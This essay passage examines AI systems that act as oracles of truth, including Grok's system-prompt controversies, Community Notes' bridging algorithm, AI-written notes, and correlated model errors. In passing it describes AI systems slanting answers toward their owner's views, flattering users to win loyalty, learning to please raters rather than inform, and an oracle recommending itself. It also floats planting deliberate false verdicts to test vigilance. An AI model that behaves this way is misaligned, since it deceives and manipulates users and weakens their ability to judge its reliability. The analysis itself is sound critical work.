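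The essay's best example is Mill's campaign for women's suffrage. Parliament rejected his proposal in 1867, but his opponents had to defend their views in public, where others could attack them. An oracle trained on the respectable opinion of the 1860s would probably have called the matter settled.

But the objection asks too much of individuals. Marchal and colleagues, following the philosopher John Hardwig, note that nobody has time to master every subject, so everyone already depends on scientists, journalists and other experts. The woman with high cholesterol didn't test her medicine or check the laboratory that measured her blood. If people have tested a machine at least as well as a cardiologist, it would be odd to say that she may trust the cardiologist about eggs but has to work everything out herself when the machine advises her.

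Mill's argument applies much better to a whole society than to one person. Somebody has to be willing and able to challenge the accepted view of eggs, but it doesn't have to be her. Her trust in the cardiologist is reasonable partly because other doctors can contradict him. An oracle would weaken that protection if specialists also began accepting its answers unchecked, and the study of Polish doctors suggests that specialists can become dependent too.

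The Cosmos Institute prefers AI that helps people see disagreements to AI that settles them. It acknowledges that debate doesn't always defeat falsehood, and that false beliefs can become more persuasive when challenged and last for centuries. Its advice is good for questions about values or unsettled scientific questions, but a parent who asks how much medicine to give a feverish child needs to be told the dose.

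### What it costs to keep people thinking

Designers can make people think before they accept an answer, but this takes time and people dislike it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared several designs by asking 199 people to make meals healthier with an AI's help. Some participants decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoyed thinking hard.

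Explanations often fail to help people check an oracle, though they seem less of a burden because readers can skip them. Marchal and colleagues cite evidence that people may ignore a complicated explanation or trust the system more just because it gives one. Lack and colleagues describe an experiment on diagnosing skin conditions in which AI explanations made lay people more likely to follow wrong advice, while experienced doctors resisted it better. So explanations may be least useful to people without expertise, who most need an oracle.

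Suppose the woman has twelve claims about eggs to consider. A 30-second wait before each verdict would add six minutes. Writing down her own guess first might take a minute per claim, or twelve minutes. People in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes per claim to question two debaters, so she would need about 132 minutes. If debate improved her accuracy as much as it did theirs, by 6.9 percentage points, she would get 0.8 more claims right on average, and few people would spend more than two hours for that.

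She could save the debate for the one claim that would change what she eats. For the other eleven claims, Marchal and colleagues suggest simple visual marks that distinguish a scientific consensus from something the system found on a few blogs, with the evidence one click away. She might guess before seeing the answer only when she wants to learn the subject. A system could suggest the slower methods when a mistake would do serious harm, but it should let her refuse, or she will switch to a system that doesn't suggest them.

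Designers could also borrow a method from airport security, where scanners sometimes show staff a fake image of a weapon to keep them alert. An oracle could make one verdict in fifty false and reveal the error before the user acted on it. Someone who read twelve verdicts a day would meet a false one about every four days and find out whether she had noticed. The method would be a poor idea for medical doses, and some users would hate it, but it would measure their vigilance directly and take almost none of their time.

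## Who sets the standards, and whether there should be one oracle or many

Anyone who adds false verdicts to an oracle's answers to keep readers alert has to know which verdicts are false, so they have already chosen a standard of truth. Better accuracy doesn't remove the need to choose one. Even if the system is perfectly calibrated, a person still has to decide how confident it must be before it gives a verdict, because a higher threshold means fewer errors but also fewer verdicts.

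Someone also has to decide which sources count and what to leave out. A system that ignores every egg study funded by producers will avoid some bias but also miss some good research. An accurate page about eggs might cover only heart health, or it might also cover food prices and hen welfare, and evidence about cholesterol can't show which page is better.

Finally, someone has to decide who may appeal. A researcher may believe that the system has misread her trial, or a restaurant owner may believe that it has repeated a false rumour about his kitchen. If only the company can reopen a verdict, mistakes will stand until the company chooses to correct them. If anyone can, egg producers, who have more money at stake, will appeal far more often than people who eat eggs.

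### How owners have used their control

In spring 2023, Elon Musk announced a plan for TruthGPT, a chatbot that he called a "maximum truth-seeking AI". His interviewer, Tucker Carlson, suggested that it could be the Republican party's search engine, according to *AI Shouldn't Decide What's True* (Bailey and Schneider, 2023). Bailey and Schneider argue that people know something only if they can justify it through a process they can follow, and that nobody can find such a justification in a chatbot's billions of numbers. Their argument is too strong when an answer links to evidence that readers can check. But it applies to the decisions a chatbot's owner makes before anyone asks a question, because readers rarely see them.

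Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, released its chatbot as Grok. Developers steer a chatbot partly through written instructions given to it before each conversation, and Grok's record shows how much a few lines can affect its answers. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had acted without permission, and the company removed the line. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. The company blamed another unauthorised change and started to publish the instructions.

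In July 2025, Grok's published instructions were to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler in public posts. The company deleted the line about political incorrectness, then blamed a different set of outdated instructions that had been active for 16 hours. So outsiders who read the published text had not seen all of Grok's instructions.

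The *New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its instructions. *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025) reported that by 11 July the changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third, mostly those on social issues. The results show that an owner can change the political slant of a model's answers within weeks, without retraining it, but they don't show which answers were more accurate.

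An AI oracle may defer to its owner's views without being instructed to. When the programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched for Musk's posts on the subject before it replied. Willison found no instruction to do this. He thought the search probably resulted from the model having information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. The company then added an instruction to rely on independent analysis.

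Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes, applies an owner's standard to a whole body of knowledge. It opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. *What Did Elon Change?* (Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis, 2025) compared almost all of them with Wikipedia. Much of the text closely followed Wikipedia's, but articles on elected officials and controversial topics differed more than others. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, including dozens of links to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars.

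Grokipedia was founded to reject Wikipedia's judgement, so Wikipedia's list of unreliable sources is a questionable standard for assessing it. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore also used quality ratings by outside scholars, which supported the same conclusion. The two encyclopedias also handle appeals differently. Wikipedia's editors argue about a source on public pages, whereas Grokipedia's readers can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects.

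Google's preferences, like Musk's, have overridden accuracy. In early 2024, its Gemini model drew a Viking with African features and a nineteenth-century German with Asian ones, because Google had designed it to favor ethnic diversity. Santiago Ramos, an editor at the online magazine Wisdom of Crowds, found nothing offensive in the pictures but was alarmed that an AI would rewrite history.

### What governments have asked for

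President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* cites the Gemini pictures as an example. The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not favour ideological dogmas, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as one. If an agency cancels a contract because a model breaks the rules, the vendor may have to pay for the model's removal.

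Few people would object to the truth-seeking principle as written, but it doesn't specify who decides which information is reliable. The neutrality principle is harder to defend because its only examples of dogma are one side's beliefs.

The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Vendors have to supply documents about how their model works and what uses they allow, and give users a way to report bad answers. The guidance contains no official list of truths, which limits the danger of censorship but also lets vendors comply largely through paperwork.

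An early case suggests that agencies would not read the order strictly. In August 2025, Public Citizen, a consumer group, and its allies asked the budget office to keep Grok out of government, arguing that its recent behaviour failed the order's standard. A month later, the government's purchasing agency announced a deal to offer Grok to every federal agency for 42 cents each. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias that autumn. Pressure from the government, a large customer, may have encouraged them, though they had other reasons too.

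European law deals with some of the same decisions without setting a standard of truth. The AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of what they trained on, so outsiders learn something about which sources they used. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to explain how they rank content, assess risks to public debate and pay for independent audits. It also gives users a right to appeal when a platform removes their posts, but someone who thinks a chatbot answered a question about eggs wrongly has no comparable right.

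China's rules go much further. Its 2023 measures for public AI services require developers to improve accuracy and uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, they must reject a source of training text if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful, categories that include political offences. A model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Users can't tell whether a model is refusing because of these rules or because it doesn't know the answer.

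### A standard set by a public body

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, proposes an official standard for what AI systems say. People punish one another for lying, but a lie requires an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish in a machine. Evans and colleagues would therefore judge the system's statements and penalise negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when a system of that kind could feasibly have recognised this. Some institutions would test systems before release, and others would rule on complaints afterwards.

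Not every error would violate this standard. A chatbot that repeated the findings of a respected trial on eggs wouldn't violate it if the trial later turned out to be fraudulent, but would if the journal had retracted the trial a year before the chatbot repeated them. The standard would become stricter as systems improved, because they could recognise more falsehoods.

Evans and colleagues warn that a government or another powerful group could capture these institutions and use them for censorship or propaganda. A captured institution could do this without inventing any facts, by punishing doubtful statements that embarrassed the government and overlooking equally doubtful ones that helped it.

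A well-meaning body can also be too sure. In February 2021, after consulting health organisations, Facebook began to remove posts claiming that people had made the COVID-19 virus. It dropped the rule in May, when more scientists and the US government were treating a laboratory origin as worth investigating. The claim may still be false, but Facebook had treated an open question as settled, and because it did so for all its users at once, they could not easily see that it was still open.

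In *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell found that European law imposed such duties only in certain sectors and relationships, and proposed a broader one for companies that provide language models. They worry less about blatant errors than about "careless speech", answers that are subtly wrong, oversimplified or one-sided and that slowly damage public knowledge. They want open, democratic processes to shape the models, rather than a company's private idea of truth.

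Ramos raises a deeper objection to any official oracle. Democracy is a bet that ordinary people can deliberate and choose. If they accept a machine as the authority on technical and even moral questions, he asks, when will somebody argue that they should no longer rule? An oracle that kept to facts would leave voters to choose the goals, but its thresholds and omissions would still depend on how much people value different outcomes. A government that called these choices technical would take some decisions away from voters.

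### Competing oracles

If no single body deserves this much power, people could choose among rival oracles without first agreeing on a standard. A company that slanted its answers would then risk losing customers, and a reader could notice an error when another oracle gave a different answer.

The weakness is that people can shop for the answer they want, as Carlson's suggestion of a party search engine implies. Suppose there are five oracles, each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. A woman who starts with even odds on a claim picks one oracle in advance, and it confirms the claim. She should now be 80% confident. If instead she tries one after another until some oracle confirms it, she would find one 67% of the time even when the claim was false:

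1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

Suppose someone is 50% confident in a claim and consults up to five oracles, stopping when one agrees with her. If each oracle is independently right 80% of the time, she would find one that agrees 67% of the time when the claim is false and almost always when it is true. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.5, and remembering only that an oracle agreed should raise her confidence to just 60%. The majority view of all five would be right 94% of the time. Competition between oracles helps people who compare their answers, but someone who relies on a favourite will not see the disagreement, and a company can earn her loyalty by flattering her.

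### A standard set by readers who usually disagree

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets volunteers propose short notes that correct a post or add context. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows it to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This method is a form of bridging, which means ranking things by how well they appeal to people on different sides of a divide.

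Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the method when X was still Twitter and the feature had its original name. They predict each rating with the formula

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The constant μ reflects how readily people in general rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's own helpfulness, which determines whether people see the note. The formula resembles the one that Cortes and Lawrence used for conference reviews, with viewpoint added.

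The program finds the numbers that best reproduce a table of people's ratings of notes, without being told who is on the left or the right. Wojcik and colleagues penalised large values of μ, iᵤ and iₙ five times as heavily as large viewpoint values, so the model fits as much of the ratings as possible using viewpoint. A note's iₙ therefore measures only the support that viewpoint doesn't account for. In the 2022 version, X showed a note if its iₙ was at least 0.40 and marked it unhelpful if its iₙ was −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings.

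Suppose μ is 0.20, iᵤ is 0 for every rater, so all are equally lenient, and viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Two notes each receive 200 ratings.

| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the left | 1 of 10 | 66 of 100 |
| Helpful ratings from the right | 171 of 190 | 70 of 100 |
| All helpful ratings | 86% | 68% |
| Note's viewpoint, fₙ | 0.40 | 0.02 |
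| Note's helpfulness, iₙ | 0.30 | 0.48 |

For the partisan note, the formula gives 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.90 on the right and 0.20 + 0.30 − 0.40 = 0.10 on the left, which matches the ratings. Its helpfulness of 0.30 is too low, so X wouldn't show it. The bridging note passes with 0.48 despite having fewer supporters. An earlier rule at Twitter, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful, would have made the opposite choice. (The example leaves out the penalties, which pull all these numbers towards zero, especially when a note has few ratings.)

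Wojcik and colleagues tested the method in surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw notes it selected were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes the 84% rule selected. The researchers had used that survey to choose the method, so the 41% figure is probably too high. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26%. In a separate experiment on Twitter itself, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or share the posts.

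Both sides of a divide can agree on something false, and a note that corrects their shared mistake will fail. The 2022 version also had only one scale of viewpoints, which in practice followed politics, so it would have done little about a dispute between vegans and egg farmers if both groups were spread evenly across the parties. Before the final calculation, it dropped raters who had matched the provisional result less than 66% of the time. This keeps out vandals, but also anyone who is often right when most people are wrong. Together with a similar rule for people who wrote poor notes, it removed about half the raters.

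The results have been better than these objections might suggest. In a 2024 study in *JAMA*, Matthew Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Good notes also draw on outside expertise, and about one in twenty cites a professional fact-checker, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, a 2026 literature review by Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues. Meta's own version replaces outside fact-checkers in the United States and is being tested in 16 Latin American countries, according to the company's *Community Notes* page. If fact-checkers lose their income as a result, volunteers will have fewer fact-checks to cite.

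### Late notes and missing notes

Notes appear slowly because a draft has to collect ratings from both sides. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports a median delay of more than 15 hours after the post. One study in Mohammadi and colleagues' review found an average of 15 hours, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. Another found that only 13.5% of helpful notes had appeared by the time a post reached half of its eventual spread.

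Most draft notes never appear. Of the posts for which somebody had proposed a note, 91% had none that raters judged helpful. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that users never saw 74% of the accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election. An accurate note is less likely to pass the more its subject divides people. ISD suspects this would be hard to fix, because people might trust the notes less if they covered more contested subjects.

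Organised groups can also keep a note from being shown. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram conspiracy channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark a note about Jacqueline Kennedy as unhelpful. The note, which had been on display, lost its status after about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused this, but in simulations even a small share of bad raters could keep helpful notes from appearing.

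A public body, competing oracles and a bridging system therefore respond very differently to the same disagreement.

| | Experts disagree | Experts agree but the public is split | Easiest abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | One ruling for everyone, perhaps "undecided" | Usually sides with the experts | Appoint loyal members |
| Competing oracles | Several different verdicts | Each side can find an ally | Flatter a loyal audience |
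| Bridging among readers | Usually no note | Often no note | Organise the raters |

An oracle can reasonably stay silent on the dispute over COVID-19's origin, but silence is a poor response to a post that gives a dangerous dose of a medicine, even if the public is split over whether to trust doctors.

### What AI-written notes have changed

Since September 2025, X has let outside programs propose notes, while human volunteers still decide which ones appear. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) argues for this arrangement on the grounds that people will trust the notes because a varied community approved them, whether a person or a program wrote them.

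Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested AI note-writing with their own program over three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, and 13% of the AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18% of the human ones. But the program couldn't access a post until enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones, at 0.21 to 0.18.

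Raters on the left, right and centre all tended to prefer the AI notes, though the advantage was smallest on the right. They thought the AI notes had better sources and less biased language. But they also called the AI notes unnecessary more often, in 37% of critical ratings compared with 26% for human notes, often because the AI had corrected a joke.

X's owner now runs the largest such program, the Community Writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who built it, report its results for June 2026 in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). The Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. When another writer also proposed a note, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time. X showed 86% more notes a day, from human and AI writers combined, in September 2026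 than a year earlier. These are the company's own figures, but it publishes the ratings and the scoring program, so outsiders can check many of them.

Several filters keep the program from wasting volunteers' time. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note, and others reject weak drafts. After a note is published, another model checks its ratings every minute and may delete it after as few as three ratings. X also lets an AI writer publish 50 notes a day if its helpful notes outnumber its unhelpful ones by 10% of its total, and 500 a day if the margin is 20%.

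Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. Miller and colleagues conclude that AI and human writers complement each other. That is partly right, but some volunteers may not have written notes because an AI note was already there. If they lose the habit of writing, the 30% could shrink.

The human veto is also narrower than it looks, because raters can reject the notes the program writes but have no say over which posts it skips. On the largest list of candidate posts, the filter passes only 17%. The full list included 73% of the posts on which a human note succeeded, and the filtered list included 56%. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how X has begun to involve raters earlier through collaborative notes, in which an AI writes a draft and contributors rate it.

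The main writing model was also trained on what people previously found helpful, which could teach it to please raters rather than inform them. Bridging offers some protection, because people who disagree with one another are harder to please than one user, but it doesn't help when a false note would appeal to both sides.

Forethought would extend the idea to the whole web, with a small card beside any misleading claim. It estimates that covering a tweet-length passage would cost 1 to 10 cents, which is trivial for a page with thousands of readers. To save time, a model would predict whether a broad range of readers would find a card helpful, and show it before they voted. Their later reactions would correct the model. Until then, readers would see a model's guess about what people will agree on, which is even further from a judgement of truth than their actual agreement.

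### When many oracles make the same mistake

Having several oracles helps only if their mistakes differ. Suppose three systems are each wrong on 10% of claims, and a reader goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three share a mistake on 6% of claims and make the rest of their errors independently, the majority is wrong about 6.5% of the time. Adding a hundred more systems that share those mistakes would not bring the majority's error rate below 6%.

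Real models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong on one test set, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Judging forty egg studies is harder than answering multiple-choice questions, but most of these companies train on much of the same text, so there is little reason to expect the models' errors to vary more on that task.

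Community Notes is similarly concentrated, with one company's program writing more than half of the notes that people see. Li and Bakker's program, which has no connection with that company, used a version of Grok to search for evidence and an OpenAI model to write the notes. Human raters can catch a mistake that both programs make, unless they use Grok to check it.

Some volunteers evidently ask Grok when they write notes. Li and Bakker found that 2.6% of human notes linked to Grok's pages on X, more than linked to Reuters. If raters approve a volunteer's note that relies on Grok, it becomes an example of a good note for later models to learn from, and Grok's answer becomes part of the evidence for its next one.

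The same thing happens across the web. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of US news articles. In January 2026, the *Guardian* asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions, and the model's answers cited Grokipedia nine times. An error could pass from Grok to ChatGPT, then to a journalist, then to Wikipedia, where it would appear to have several independent sources.

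How bad this gets depends on how quickly people correct errors. If each round of copying adds new errors to a share n of claims, and people then correct a share c of all the errors, the share of false claims settles at about

n × (1 − c) / c

If each round adds 2 percentage points of new errors, the error rate settles at 2% when people correct half of all errors each round, and at 18% when they correct only a tenth. These rates are invented, but they show why an oracle that puts fact-checkers out of work could end up reading worse sources, even if it made no more mistakes than before.

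Models also degrade when each generation trains on the last one's output, and rare facts disappear first, as Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024. Later experiments showed that developers can largely avoid this by keeping the original human text and adding the machine-written text to it. Marchal and colleagues want technical records of where information came from, which would let a system count ten copies of an AI answer as one source.

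### Public models and outside audits

A publicly run model could give people an alternative to commercially owned oracles. Bruce Schneier, Henry Farrell and Nathan Sanders proposed one in *AI to Aid Democracy* (Schneier on Security, 2023). They pointed out that companies make political trade-offs in private, such as which viewpoints to favour and which topics to avoid, and that the public has to take their word for it. A government model could reveal what those choices involve, the way a public health plan puts pressure on private insurers. They thought its cost, hundreds of millions of dollars, was small compared with military spending, and they wanted to start with towns and states.

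Readers of the essay replied that governments have a poor record of handling inconvenient ideas and building software. A state oracle that ignored sources critical of the president would be much worse than Grok's treatment of Musk's critics. But this is mainly an argument against having only a state oracle. Competing public and private models can expose each other's slant. Switzerland has gone some way towards this. In September 2025, two of its public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose training data and methods anyone can inspect.

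Outside audits cost less than building a new model and can cover every owner's systems. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* suggests that organisations with good motives but little money should concentrate on publicly evaluating other people's systems, which would also give the larger companies a reason to behave well. An auditor could test systems for epistemic virtue and compare what a system leaves out for different users.

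When Grok ran into trouble in July 2025, outsiders could spot a suspicious line in its published instructions, but the company blamed text that it hadn't published. Auditors therefore need access to the running system, a dated record of every change, and the right to publish what they find. Researchers have the ratings and scoring program for Community Notes, so Li and Bakker could recalculate the scores themselves. The public has much less reason to trust an audit if the company pays the auditor and can suppress the report.

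### Getting people to trust the right one

Forethought expects that building good tools will become the easy part. AI systems are taking over more of research and software development, so anyone who can afford enough computing power will be able to produce a strong oracle quickly. At present, a good tool for tracking misinformation requires editorial judgement, which responsible organisations tend to have more of, but computing power is available to irresponsible organisations too. The hard part will then be showing that a tool is accurate where nobody can easily check, and getting people to trust the tools that deserve it.

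A bad oracle may be hard to replace once people trust it, because they might ask it which oracle to use and it could recommend itself. Forethought calls this trust lock-in, and thinks it could happen without anyone planning it, if a mediocre tool arrived early and its owner had a commercial interest in keeping users. It still wants careful people to release early versions, because some tool will have the advantage of being first either way. That is sensible as long as users can easily leave the early version, for instance by taking their saved sources and settings to a rival.

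The claim that winning trust will be harder than building good tools is a forecast, and it fits some subjects better than others. A forecasting system can earn trust with a public record of its predictions. In philosophy or long-term policy, where no such record exists, making a good tool may remain just as hard as getting people to use it. But recent experience supports the claim that adoption is hard. Musk could put Grok in front of everyone on X because he owned X, while the volunteers who write Wikipedia's rules on sources have no comparable way to reach people.

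Most people won't go looking for a better oracle, so Forethought suggests building it into platforms and browsers they already use, or giving it to experts they already trust. Weather satellites improve forecasts for nearly everyone, even though hardly anyone looks at the satellite data. The woman with high cholesterol may never choose an oracle, but her search engine and the software at her cardiologist's hospital will each have one. The few people who buy oracles for everyone else therefore have the greatest need to be able to tell a good one from a bad one.
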